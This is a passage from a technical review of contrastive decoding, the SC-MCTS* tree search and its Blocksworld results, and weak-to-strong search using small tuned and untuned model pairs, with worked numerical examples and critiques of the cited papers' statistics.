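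*Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses three more recent pairs. Two match in tuning and differ in size: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-1.7B. The third pairs Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its untuned version, so the contrast reflects tuning and not size. Across all three pairs, the token that contrastive decoding would choose had a log-ratio between −1 and 1 at 81.1% of positions, meaning that neither model gave it more than about 2.7 times the probability the other did. At that rate, a ten-token step would have only about two tokens with a stronger contrast, so a mismatch in style at one or both of them can decide the score.

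### Earlier checkpoints as amateurs

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. A checkpoint of the expert can serve as the amateur, since it has the same vocabulary and has learned from the same data, but less of it. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) compares checkpoints with other amateurs. An expert with about 100 million parameters generated text by contrast with each amateur. New models were then trained on a mixture of that text and the original data, and the study measured their average improvement over models trained on only the original data.

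| How the expert generated the text | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, no amateur | 2.96% |
| Amateur is the expert with part of its attention switched off at random | 3.29% |
| Amateur is a model 20 times smaller | 3.55% |
| Amateur is an early checkpoint | 4.90% |

The checkpoint, from step 500 of an 8,000-step training schedule, did best. It also raised accuracy on entity tracking to 30.4%, compared with 28.1% for ordinary sampling. That test resembles Blocksworld because the model has to follow objects through a series of changes. However, each amateur in the table is the best of several versions of its kind, the models are tiny, and the amateurs shaped training data instead of scoring steps. A checkpoint is therefore worth testing where one exists, but it may not do best.

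Chen and colleagues use an earlier checkpoint to improve fine-tuning. They first fine-tune a base model, then average its logits with those of the fine-tuned model and train both so that the averaged prediction favours the correct token. Because the base model still gives some probability to plausible wrong tokens, the fine-tuned model has to learn to score those tokens even lower. After training, they keep only the fine-tuned model. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of passes over the data, the average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.2% to 69.1% for Qwen3-4B, from 66.9% to 72.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 53.4% to 56.3% for Qwen2.5-3B.

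This method adds the weaker model's logits and relies on correct answers to supply the direction, so it doesn't show that subtracting those logits would help a search. Its test of how far apart the two models should be carries over better. With the stronger model fixed at training step 218, a weaker model from step 200 gave clearly worse results than the base model or a checkpoint from step 50, which did about equally well. The models seem to need a minimum gap, but widening it further adds little.

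In a second test, Chen and colleagues froze the base model instead of training it alongside the other model. Final accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 63.2% instead of 68.8%, although GSM8K accuracy was nearly the same. This result is less encouraging for tree search, where the amateur model never changes.

Checkpoints also have practical drawbacks. They are available only if the developer released them, and a checkpoint takes as much compute to run as the finished model. An early checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter expert would double the compute for scoring a step. A checkpoint of a smaller model from the same family, like the one O'Brien and Lewis used, avoids most of that added compute.

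### Contrasting the expert with itself

A program can also weaken the expert's input instead of using a second model. O'Brien and Lewis showed the expert examples of wrong reasoning and subtracted the resulting logits. This improved LLaMA-65B's score on GSM8K only from 51.0% to 52.0%, compared with 56.8% with a small model as the amateur. The bad examples didn't weaken the model enough, since it still solved 41.3% of the problems with them, compared with 13.5% with no reasoning examples.

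In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) weaken the input in a different way and apply the contrast only where the model is unsure. Their program measures the model's confidence at each token by how peaked its distribution is, and compares that with recent tokens. It also keeps a second copy of the text in which a meaningless placeholder replaces the tokens the model was most confident about. When confidence drops unusually low, the program runs the model on this copy and subtracts the resulting logits from the normal ones.

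They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on four mathematics contests, averaging eight runs per problem. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and contest, by 1.7 to 5.0 points and by 3.4 on average. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for secondary-school students, Qwen3-8B went from 73.8% to 78.8%. But the contests are small. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so 3.4 points is about one more problem solved. They also chose the settings using the 2025 AIME, which inflates the gains there, but the average gain on the other three contests was still about 3 points.

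A tree search would gain less from the damaged copy, because each scored step would need another pass through the full-size expert. Restricting the contrast to uncertain tokens is easier to adopt. A program could run a small amateur as usual but add up the log-ratios only where the expert spreads its probability over several tokens. In "pick up the red block", that might leave only "red", the word that determines which block to pick up. Differences in style elsewhere in the sentence would not affect the score. Nobody seems to have tested this in a search, and it would fail on steps where the expert gives a wrong token high probability.

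### What each choice costs

O'Brien and Lewis estimate that their small amateur added 2.3% to the compute of each forward pass, and that the total increase was 3.25% because the solutions were also slightly longer. For a 70-billion-parameter expert, the same calculation gives an increase per pass of 1.4% with a 1-billion-parameter amateur, 11% with an 8-billion-parameter one, and 100% when the amateur is an early checkpoint of the expert or the expert itself run on a damaged copy of its text.

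Contrastive decoding can delay text generation much more than these figures suggest, because both models have to run before each new token. Liu and colleagues reduced the delay by having a small helper draft several tokens for the expert and amateur to check together. On average, this made generation 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as plain contrastive decoding. A search that only scores finished steps avoids most of the delay, but both models still have to fit in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter amateur takes about 2 gigabytes and an 8-billion-parameter one about 16.

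### Testing a shortlist

The evidence favours an amateur from the expert's family, with similar post-training and a clear gap in ability. That usually leaves two or three candidates. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama expert, they might be the instruction-tuned models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Testing each candidate on a few hundred labelled steps from the intended task can then settle the choice.

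The steps should come from the expert's own searches, at positions where it proposed at least one good step and one bad one. In Blocksworld, a planning program can label each move by computing how many more moves it would take to reach the goal. For mathematics problems with known answers, the labels can come from rollouts.

At each position, the program records which step each model rates highest and counts how often the amateur repeats the expert's mistakes and its correct choices. Suppose the expert chooses correctly at 240 of 300 positions. A smaller amateur repeats 42 of the 60 mistakes (70%) and 144 of the correct choices (60%), so the expert is slightly more likely to be right when the two disagree. A larger amateur repeats 36 mistakes (60%) and 192 correct choices (80%), so the expert is more likely to be wrong when they disagree. With only 60 mistakes, the 70% has a standard error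 of about 6 points, so the smaller amateur's result could be chance, and settling it would take more positions.

The best amateur is the one whose contrast score most often ranks the good step first in pairs of sibling steps, one good and one bad, from the same position. The expert's log-probability alone is the baseline, and if no amateur improves on it, the contrast isn't worth adding. Suppose two amateurs rank 60 of 300 pairs differently, and the first is right on 40 of those and the second on 20. The difference of 20 pairs is about 2.6 standard errors, enough to prefer the first. To keep the comparison fair, the program should set $\beta$ on one half of the problems and compare the amateurs on the other half.

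## Running the search with the contrast score, and what the Blocksworld tests show

Once a program has a suitable amateur model, it still has to combine the contrast score with other rewards, choose branches by the total, and pass the results back up the tree. SC-MCTS* does this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the expert and a 1-billion-parameter one as the amateur. In the Blocksworld tests by Gao and colleagues, it solved slightly more puzzles than RAP, the earlier tree search method, but it is unclear from the results how much the contrast score contributed.

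### Putting three rewards on one scale

SC-MCTS* gives each step three rewards. The first is the mean JSD between the two models. The second, log-likelihood, is the expert's log-probability for the whole step. The third, self-evaluation, is the log-probability the expert assigns to a reply such as "good" when asked whether its answer is good.

The JSD can't exceed 0.69 nats, while the log-likelihood of a ten-token step might be anywhere from −2 to −20, so the sum of their raw values would depend almost entirely on the log-likelihood. Gao and colleagues criticize earlier systems, including RAP, for adding rewards with mismatched scales.

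Before the search, the expert model generates several solutions to each of a sample of problems, both models process them, and the program records the mean and standard deviation of each reward. During the search, the program subtracts the mean from each new value and divides by the standard deviation. The table shows a worked example of one step with invented numbers.

| Reward | Value | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalized |
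|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 | +2.0 |
| Log-likelihood | −14 | −12 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Self-evaluation | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.4 | +0.5 |

With equal weights, the step's total is 2.0. The method allows a different weight for each reward, but Gao and colleagues don't report the weights they used. In this example, the expert assigns the step a lower likelihood than average, but the step still gets a high total because the two models diverge more than usual.

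The sample may not match later problems, so the program keeps updating the statistics. If the JSD figures in the table came from 100 values, the new value of 0.12 moves the mean to 0.0804 and the standard deviation to 0.0203. Another step with a JSD of 0.12 would then get 1.95 instead of 2.0. The drift is slow with 100 values, but with only a few, a step's score would depend noticeably on when the search reached it.

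The values of some rewards fall into separate clusters. Gao and colleagues draw the boundaries between clusters by hand and normalize each cluster with its own mean and standard deviation. This can reverse the order of two steps. Suppose JSD values below 0.06 have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and higher values have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A step with a JSD of 0.05 then scores +2.0 and a step with a JSD of 0.08 scores −1.0, although the models diverge more on the second step. Using a single mean and standard deviation for all values would preserve the order.

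The three rewards are nearly uncorrelated, with all correlations between −0.15 and 0.15. Gao and colleagues see this as a reason to combine them, since each can add something the others lack. But low correlation doesn't show that a reward is useful, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the other rewards.

### Choosing a branch

SC-MCTS* selects branches with UCT, which gives rarely visited branches a bonus. Gao and colleagues call the weight on this bonus $C$ and found that accuracy depended heavily on it. In the example below, the program has visited the parent node nine times and must choose between two of its children.

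| Child | Value | Visits | Total with C = 1 | Total with C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 6 | 2.61 | 3.21 |
| Second | 1.4 | 2 | 2.45 | 3.50 |

The search returns to the first child when $C$ is 1 and tries the second when $C$ is 2. The choice changes at a $C$ of about 1.35.

Without normalization, the right value of $C$ could be much larger. If the rewards were raw log-likelihoods of −10 and −14 with the same visit counts, $C$ would have to exceed 9 for the search to try the second child. This is probably why Gao and colleagues found that RAP's constant was too small for the bonus to have an effect. They note that earlier systems often used the default of 1 without testing other values.

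They chose $C$ by comparing accuracy on Blocksworld and describe no separate set of puzzles for tuning, so some of the benefit may be specific to the test puzzles. Someone applying the method to another task would have to tune $C$ again, which requires problems with known answers or a checker, even though the rewards need neither.

Normalization puts the rewards on a common scale but doesn't limit them, so an unusual step's reward can be five or ten standard deviations from the mean. Asai and Wissow note in *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning* that the rule behind UCT assumes bounded rewards. In earlier work, they found that this rule did poorly with unbounded estimates of the distance to a goal, and that a rule designed for normally distributed rewards did better. Nobody seems to have tried such a rule with a contrast score. Capping the normalized values would be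 a simpler precaution.

The visit counts can also mislead. Two branches of a language tree may contain the same idea in different words, and UCT counts their visits separately, so a search can use compute on repeats. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) replaces the counts with learned estimates that related decisions share, and reports better results than strong MCTS baselines on mathematics with tools and on search tasks. The problem is simpler in Blocksworld, where different orders of moves can produce the same arrangement of blocks, because a program can detect identical arrangements exactly and merge their branches.

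### Looking ahead and passing values back

Each iteration of SC-MCTS* has five stages:

1. The program starts at the root and follows the child with the highest UCT total until it reaches a node with no children. If that node's value has reached a preset threshold, the search stops.
2. The expert proposes several next steps. The program scores each one with the combined reward and updates the statistics.
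3. From the best of these steps, the program looks a few moves ahead. At each move it generates some candidates, continues with the best one and remembers the highest reward it has seen.
4. It replaces the step's value with a weighted average of the step's own reward and that highest reward.
5. It updates the values of the nodes above.

In the main tests, the program runs ten iterations and then returns the steps that lead to the highest-valued node in the tree. It uses fixed rules to work out the arrangement of blocks after each move, whereas RAP was designed to have the language model predict it.

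Two details matter for reproducing the method. In the printed algorithm, the highest reward in stage 3 starts at zero. Normalized rewards also average about zero, so a look-ahead in which every step scores below average gives the step being evaluated the same value as an average look-ahead would. It is also unclear how the expert proposes several different steps, because Gao and colleagues report greedy sampling, which always returns the same text for the same prompt. The program may choose from a list of legal moves, as RAP does.

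In stage 5, SC-MCTS* departs from the usual practice of averaging. For a path of $n$ nodes with values $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it computes

$$V = \sum_{i=2}^{n} g(p_i - p_{i-1}) - 0.1\,n$$

where $g$ leaves an increase unchanged, limits a decrease to −0.1 and then halves it. The last term penalizes long paths. Gao and colleagues designed this rule to favour paths that improve steadily, and they illustrate it with a plan that achieves 0, 25, 50 and then 75% of its goal. The table applies the formula to that path and to two others.

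| Node values | Sum of increments | Path value |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0, 0.50, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.50 − 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0 | −0.40 |

The formula gives the uneven path a higher value than the steady one, which is the opposite of its purpose. A drop lowers the value by at most 0.05, however large it is, while the recovery raises it by the full amount. Counting drops in full would make the two paths equal, and weighting drops more heavily than gains would give the steady path the higher value.

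The third path shows a more basic mismatch. Counting only increases is reasonable when node values measure how much of the task is complete. In SC-MCTS*, they come from rewards for individual steps, so a path of four excellent steps gets a lower value than one that starts badly and improves. The code may differ from the printed formula here, but until someone checks, the ordinary average is safer.

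### Drafting steps with the small model

Tree search is slow because the large model has to generate every candidate step, and each token takes a full pass through the model. SC-MCTS* speeds this up with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as it would to score a finished step.

The check ensures that the text follows the large model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the small model drafts a token with probability $q$, and the large model gives that token probability $p$. The program keeps the token if $q$ is no greater than $p$, and otherwise keeps it with probability $p/q$. When it rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does. Each of these tokens is chosen with probability proportional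 to that difference.

In the three-token example from earlier, the expert gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the amateur gives them 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The amateur drafts B 65% of the time, and the program keeps it in 0.25/0.65, or 38%, of those cases. In the rest it switches to A, the only token to which the expert gives a higher probability than the amateur does. B's final probability is 0.65 × 0.38 = 0.25. A's is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, where the 0.40 comes from the rejected drafts of B. Both match the expert's probabilities.

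Drafting with a 1-billion-parameter model made the 70-billion-parameter expert 51.9% faster per node. For a 405-billion-parameter expert, an 8-billion-parameter drafter increased speed by about 100%, while the 1-billion-parameter model helped less. If the drafter is too weak, the expert rejects too many of its tokens.

Gao and colleagues point out that a search with a contrast score already has a small model loaded and can use it for the drafts. A good drafter has to be as similar to the expert as possible, because the share of drafted tokens the program keeps, 60% in the example, falls as the models' distributions move apart. The contrast, however, may be more informative with a very different amateur, so their algorithm accepts separate small models for the two jobs.

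Speculative decoding speeds up the search without changing the quality of its steps, and RAP could use it too. It seems to account for the whole difference in compute between RAP and SC-MCTS*. RAP used about 450 GPU hours with Llama-3.1-70B. Dividing this by 1.519, the speedup from speculative decoding, gives 296 hours, compared with about 300 reported for SC-MCTS*. For the older Llama-3-70B, the same calculation gives 276 hours, compared with a reported 280.

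### Accuracy on Blocksworld

The tests use a standard set of 600 puzzles that take between 2 and 16 moves, and Gao and colleagues report results for those that take 2 to 12. The tests have an easy and a hard setting, which differ mainly in the prompt. The prompt's four worked examples take the same number of moves as the puzzle in the easy setting, but can take any number in the hard one. Removing the puzzles used as examples leaves 540 in the easy setting and 590 in the hard one.

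| Method | Easy | Hard | GPU hours, both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, single chain | 34.4% | 27.3% | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, RAP | 58.0% | 57.0% | 450 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, SC-MCTS* | 60.3% | 58.6% | 300 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, single chain | 58.5% | 59.2% | 75 |
| o1-mini, four examples | 51.7% | 49.7% | not available |

Search did much better than a single chain, but SC-MCTS* beat RAP by only 2.3 and 1.7 points, or about 12 and 10 puzzles. Each of these leads would be less than one standard error if the runs were independent. With Llama-3-70B as the expert, the leads were 1.7 and 3.6 points. SC-MCTS* led in all four comparisons, but they use largely the same puzzles, so they are not independent confirmations.

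The improvement over RAP was also uneven. In the easy setting, 10 of the 12 extra puzzles SC-MCTS* solved needed ten moves, and it solved fewer six-move puzzles than RAP (77.2% against 80.0%). In the hard setting, it solved fewer ten-move puzzles than RAP (17.0% against 18.8%).

Both searches did poorly on long plans. In the easy setting, SC-MCTS* solved every two-move puzzle but only 19.4% of the twelve-move puzzles, while the 405-billion-parameter model solved 41.7% of the twelve-move puzzles with a single chain. In the hard setting, SC-MCTS* solved 21.7% of the twelve-move puzzles and the single chain solved 52.2%. Gao and colleagues suggest that ten iterations may be too few for the larger trees. Accuracy rose steadily over the first seven iterations and more slowly after that, so more iterations might not help much unless the scores for early steps also improved.

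The paper's results table seems to contain copying errors. For Llama-3-70B with a single chain, five of the six figures are identical in the easy and hard settings, although the prompts and puzzles differ. The row for SC-MCTS* with Llama-3.1-70B gives 45.03% for eight-move puzzles in the easy setting, but *PlanU* lists 143 such puzzles, and no whole number out of 143 gives that percentage. The same figure appears in a hard-setting row for RAP, where it fits 68 out of 151. An error of this kind could change the easy-setting average by a point or more, which matters because the lead is only 2.3 points.

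### The comparison with o1-mini

Gao and colleagues say that SC-MCTS* outperforms o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024, by an average of 17.4%. This appears to be a relative difference from o1-mini's scores with four examples. SC-MCTS* scored 1.166 and 1.181 times as high, an average lead of 17.4%. In percentage points, the lead is about 9.

The o1-mini scores may also be too low. When the prompt contains no examples, the easy and hard settings are almost the same test, because the two sets share at least 530 puzzles. Yet o1-mini solved 44.6% in the easy setting and only 20.3% in the hard one. On six-move puzzles, it solved 51.0% in the easy setting and 17.8% in the hard one.

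Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that o1-mini solved 56.6% of all 600 puzzles without examples. Because the related model o1-preview did not always follow formatting instructions, they had another model convert its plans to a standard form before checking them. Gao and colleagues may have marked correct plans as wrong because of their format. If o1-mini's score were 56.6%, SC-MCTS* would lead it by 2 to 4 points.

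Llama-3.1-405B also did better in their tests, solving 62.6% of problems without examples, more than SC-MCTS* solved in either setting. Gao and colleagues got 54.8% and 47.6% from the same model without examples, using a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They estimate that the compression lowers performance by about 2%, so differences in prompts or in how the programs read the answers probably explain most of the gap.

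### What the extra compute buys

SC-MCTS* used about 43 times as many GPU hours as a single chain from the same expert. It used about four times as many as a single chain from the 405-billion-parameter model, which was roughly as accurate as SC-MCTS*. Across both settings, SC-MCTS* used about 27 minutes of GPU time per solved puzzle, and the larger model used about 7 minutes. On these figures, someone with access to both models would do better to run the larger one once.

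The search does need less memory than a 405-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits per parameter, that model takes up about 200 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit on two of the 80-gigabyte graphics processors used in the tests. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on one, with room for the amateur model. The search could therefore make sense for someone who has only one processor and can accept the wait.

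A fairer test would give a simpler method the same compute. In 300 GPU hours, the 70-billion-parameter model could write about 43 separate plans for each puzzle, and Blocksworld's built-in checker could pick out one that works. Gao and colleagues didn't run this test. On tasks without a checker, a majority vote could choose among the plans instead.

Two results suggest that a simpler method might do well. Valmeekam and Kambhampati's group had earlier reached 82% on a subset of the same puzzles by having a language model propose plans, running each one through an exact checker, and letting the model try again. Valmeekam later found in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* that other ways of using more compute at inference time could do just as well as o1 for the same price.

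### What the ablation can and can't show

The most direct evidence on the contrast score comes from an ablation on the six-move puzzles in the hard setting. Gao and colleagues started with random rewards and added the parts of SC-MCTS* one by one. The percentages are consistent with a set of 152 puzzles, so the number solved can be calculated.

| Search | Accuracy | Puzzles solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
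| Random rewards | 55.9% | 85 | |
| + JSD | 62.5% | 95 | +10 |
| + log-likelihood | 67.8% | 103 | +8 |
| + self-evaluation | 70.4% | 107 | +4 |
| + normalization | 73.7% | 112 | +5 |
| + tuned C | 78.9% | 120 | +8 |
| + increment rule | 80.9% | 123 | +3 |

Together, the changes clearly helped, since an increase from 85 to 123 is far more than chance would explain. It is less clear that each one helped. The increase from 85 to 95 is about 1.2 standard errors if the two runs are independent, and another draw of random rewards might have changed the starting score by several puzzles. A puzzle-by-puzzle comparison would be more sensitive, but Gao and colleagues report only the totals.

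The order of the additions also favours the JSD. It was the first reward to replace random numbers, so it received credit for any information it shares with the log-likelihood. Hao and colleagues found that RAP performed well on similar puzzles with log-likelihood alone. If log-likelihood alone would also have raised the number solved here from 85 to 103, the JSD added nothing. To test this, Gao and colleagues would have had to run the search using log-likelihood and self-evaluation, with and without the JSD.

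Without normalization, the JSD may have had almost no influence in the third and fourth rows. In the worked example, the log-likelihood's standard deviation is 200 times the JSD's, so a sum of the raw values would rank steps almost entirely by log-likelihood. The real figures will differ, but the JSD's maximum is so low that it could rarely outweigh even a one-nat difference in log-likelihood. The rise to 112 after normalization could have come from the JSD gaining some influence, or just from a better balance between the other two rewards.

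RAP solved 119 of the same 152 puzzles, more than SC-MCTS* did with all three rewards and normalization. SC-MCTS* moved ahead only after Gao and colleagues tuned $C$, which added 8 puzzles. If similar tuning added even 4 puzzles to RAP's total, the two systems would tie. RAP may also have had an advantage, because its original Blocksworld reward includes a count of the goal conditions met. Gao and colleagues don't say whether their version of RAP kept that count.

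Much of the improvement over a single chain also came without a useful reward. The expert solved 52 of these puzzles with a single chain and 85 with a search guided by random numbers. The search applies fixed rules to keep track of the blocks and gives the expert several attempts at each move, which probably explains most of the difference. The strength of the newer expert may also matter, because RAP almost always failed when Hao and colleagues ran it without rewards.

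The choice of amateur adds another uncertainty. The experts in these tests were instruction-tuned, but the list of checkpoints gives the untuned Llama-3.2-1B as the amateur. Because the models differ in post-training, some of the divergence between them will come from style and format rather than ability. Four worked examples in a fixed format should reduce that effect, because both models can copy the format. Repeating the test with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B would show how much of the effect remains.

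Gao and colleagues also compare the distributions of the three rewards and suggest that rewards with a normal or half-normal distribution perform better. Three rewards, added in a single order, are too few to support a general rule. A normal distribution also can't be enough to make a reward useful, since random numbers can be normally distributed and would not help the search choose better steps.

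The JSD at the point of decision is the same whichever token a step chose, but it may still be useful, because the ablation results are consistent with a gain of several points as well as with no gain. There seem to be no replications of SC-MCTS* on Blocksworld or any other task.

### Blocksworld with newer models

In September 2024, before SC-MCTS* appeared, the reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 puzzles in the test set without outside search, at about 40 seconds and 42 cents per puzzle. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. However, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger puzzles that needed at least 20 moves.

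Current models handle much larger puzzles. Of the 45 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues created, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 and GPT-5 solved 21, while the best of three conventional planners, limited to 30 minutes per task, solved 29. GPT-4.1, which has no special training for reasoning, solved 3. When random strings replaced all the meaningful names, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 and GPT-5 solved 12. Familiar examples may still have helped Gemini 3 Pro, since the related Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized Blocksworld from its structure alone.

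The Gemini models' reasoning text helps explain why they don't need a score for each move. They often put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up, which works for any Blocksworld puzzle. In the three-block puzzle from earlier, the blocks are already on the table, so this strategy puts red on blue before orange on red and avoids the tempting wrong first move.

The strategy can produce plans longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on puzzles in which each tower contained two blocks needed for the goal, so the order of clearing them mattered. It solved about 58% of these, the same as when each tower contained one such block, but the share for which it found the shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than the shortest ones. A search might still help here if its reward takes plan length into account.

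Older open models without training for reasoning still have trouble with the basic puzzle. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B solved 30% of 40 Blocksworld problems, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma2-9B each solved 40%, and Mistral-7B solved none. A good step score could still noticeably improve these results, so such models would suit a repeat of the SC-MCTS* ablation. The smaller ones also take far less compute to run than a 70-billion-parameter expert.

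## Guiding a large model with a pair of small ones

SC-MCTS* gives a step a higher reward when the large expert model's predictions differ from those of a small amateur model. Other methods use small models to guide the expert. In one kind of search, the expert proposes steps and two small models score them, one tuned for the task and the other its untuned version. This score has a clearer mathematical justification than the contrast between an expert and an amateur, but most tests of it measured sentiment, summaries and helpfulness rather than reasoning.

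### Training on a weaker model's labels

The idea of a small model as a guide comes from research on AI safety. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the human supervisor. Their experiment has three stages:

1. They fine-tune a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples.
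2. They fine-tune a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{large model on weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model on correct labels} - \text{small model}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 70% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of zero means the large model did no better than the small one, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

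On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model about as capable as GPT-2 supplied the labels. With an extra training term that encourages confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. Results were poor for predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, and no method worked well in every setting. Burns and colleagues attribute the successes to abilities the large model already gained in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which of them to use.

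A tree search can't benefit in the same way, because it trains nothing. A model trained on thousands of imperfect labels can learn the general pattern and ignore some of the mistakes. A search uses each score as it is, so if the small model overrates a bad step, the search follows it.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the large model outperforms its weak teacher by at least the amount they disagree. This doesn't justify rewarding disagreement in a search, because the theorem is about a large model trained on the teacher's outputs, and the expert in SC-MCTS* isn't trained on the amateur's.

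### Why a tuned and untuned pair can score unfinished text

Tuning a model on human preferences usually balances two aims. The model should earn a high reward $r$ for its complete responses, and it should stay close to the model it started from. If $\pi_0$ is the untuned model and $\pi$ the tuned one, tuning maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the untuned model, not the contrast weight from earlier.

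The reward arrives only at the end, but the best possible tuned model has to choose every token with the end in mind. Let $V(s)$ be the value of an unfinished text $s$, meaning the reward this model can expect from there, minus the penalty it will still incur. If token $a$ turns $s$ into $s'$, the best choice of probabilities is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

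where $r(s,a)$ is zero except at the last token of the response. Tuning therefore raises the probability of tokens that improve the prospects and lowers the probability of those that harm them. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

Adding this up over the first $n$ tokens cancels every value except the first and last:

$$\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{\pi(y_i \mid s_{i-1})}{\pi_0(y_i \mid s_{i-1})} = V(s_n) - V(s_0)$$

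The starting value $V(s_0)$ is the same for every branch of the search, so ranking unfinished texts by their log-ratio gives the same order as ranking them by value. For a complete response, the sum is the reward minus $V(s_0)$.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a successful plan for the three-block puzzle earns a reward of 1, a failed one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The untuned model is more likely to pick up the orange block, but it succeeds more often after picking up the red one.

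| First step | Untuned probability | Untuned model's chance of success afterwards | Tuned probability | β × log-ratio | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up red | 0.40 | 50% | 0.63 | +0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pick up orange | 0.60 | 10% | 0.37 | −0.24 | 0.25 |

From a starting value of 0.49, picking up red raises the value by 0.23 and picking up orange lowers it by 0.24, as the log-ratios indicate. If the plan that starts with red succeeds, its remaining tokens add another 0.28, for a total of 0.51, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value. Scoring the first step takes one pass through each small model and doesn't require sampling any completions.

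This works only if the program sums the log-ratios. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens is safer when comparing an expert with an amateur, but here it would also divide the value by the length of the text. The log-ratio of a single step gives the change in value, so it measures progress, like the quantity Setlur and colleagues estimate from completions.

In practice, the result is only approximate because it assumes that tuning found the best possible model, which real training does not. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common tuning method, compares only complete responses, so its training never directly checks the score of a partial one. The value also describes what the small tuned model could achieve from a partial response, so the score will be too low if the expert could finish a difficult plan but the small model couldn't.

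### Why the result does not cover an expert and an amateur

The derivation assumes that the tuned model was made by training the untuned one to earn more reward, so the difference between them carries information about that reward. A 70-billion-parameter expert and a 1-billion-parameter amateur don't have this relationship. Both were trained to predict text, and neither is a tuned version of the other.

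A reward of $\beta \ln(p_e/p_a)$ for a complete text still fits them. With this reward, the best possible tuning of the amateur would produce exactly the expert, and the log-ratio of an unfinished text is its value. But such a reward exists for any two models that assign nonzero probability to the same texts. It only measures how much more typical a text is of the expert than of the amateur. A correct move can raise it, and so can an unusual name or a turn of phrase that the expert is more likely to use.

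A pair of small models avoids part of this problem because errors that both models share cancel out. Suppose the expert gives a rare but correct word a probability of 0.2, and both small models give it 0.001. The log-ratio between the expert and either small model is 5.3, enough to outweigh all the other words in most steps, while the log-ratio between the two small models is zero.

The behavior the pair rewards depends on its tuning. If the tuning rewarded polite and helpful replies, a high value predicts politeness and helpfulness, so a Blocksworld search would need a pair tuned to solve problems correctly.

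### Weak-to-strong search

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use the log-ratio of a small pair to guide a larger model. Their search keeps $W$ unfinished responses at a time and works in chunks of $L$ tokens:

1. The expert continues each of the $W$ responses in $K$ different ways, adding up to $L$ tokens each time.
2. The small pair computes the log-ratio of each of the $W \times K$ longer responses, counting from the prompt.
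3. The program keeps the $W$ responses with the highest log-ratios and discards the rest.
4. It repeats these steps until all the responses it has kept are complete, then returns the one with the highest log-ratio.

The program needs only text from the expert, so the expert can have a different vocabulary from the small models or run behind an interface that hides its probabilities. Every candidate is sampled from the expert, so the search rarely considers text that is improbable under the expert and needs no separate plausibility constraint. More candidates and shorter chunks give the small models more influence, which increases the risk of over-optimization.

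Zhou and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with one of its own, and the score is the percentage of wins after a correction for length. They used two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu. Alone, the tuned Zephyr model scored only 13.2% and the tuned Tulu model 9.5%. In best-of-N, the large model writes N complete responses and the same log-ratio is used to choose one. N was 16 for Llama-3-8B and 4 for the others, matching the number of candidates in each round of the search.

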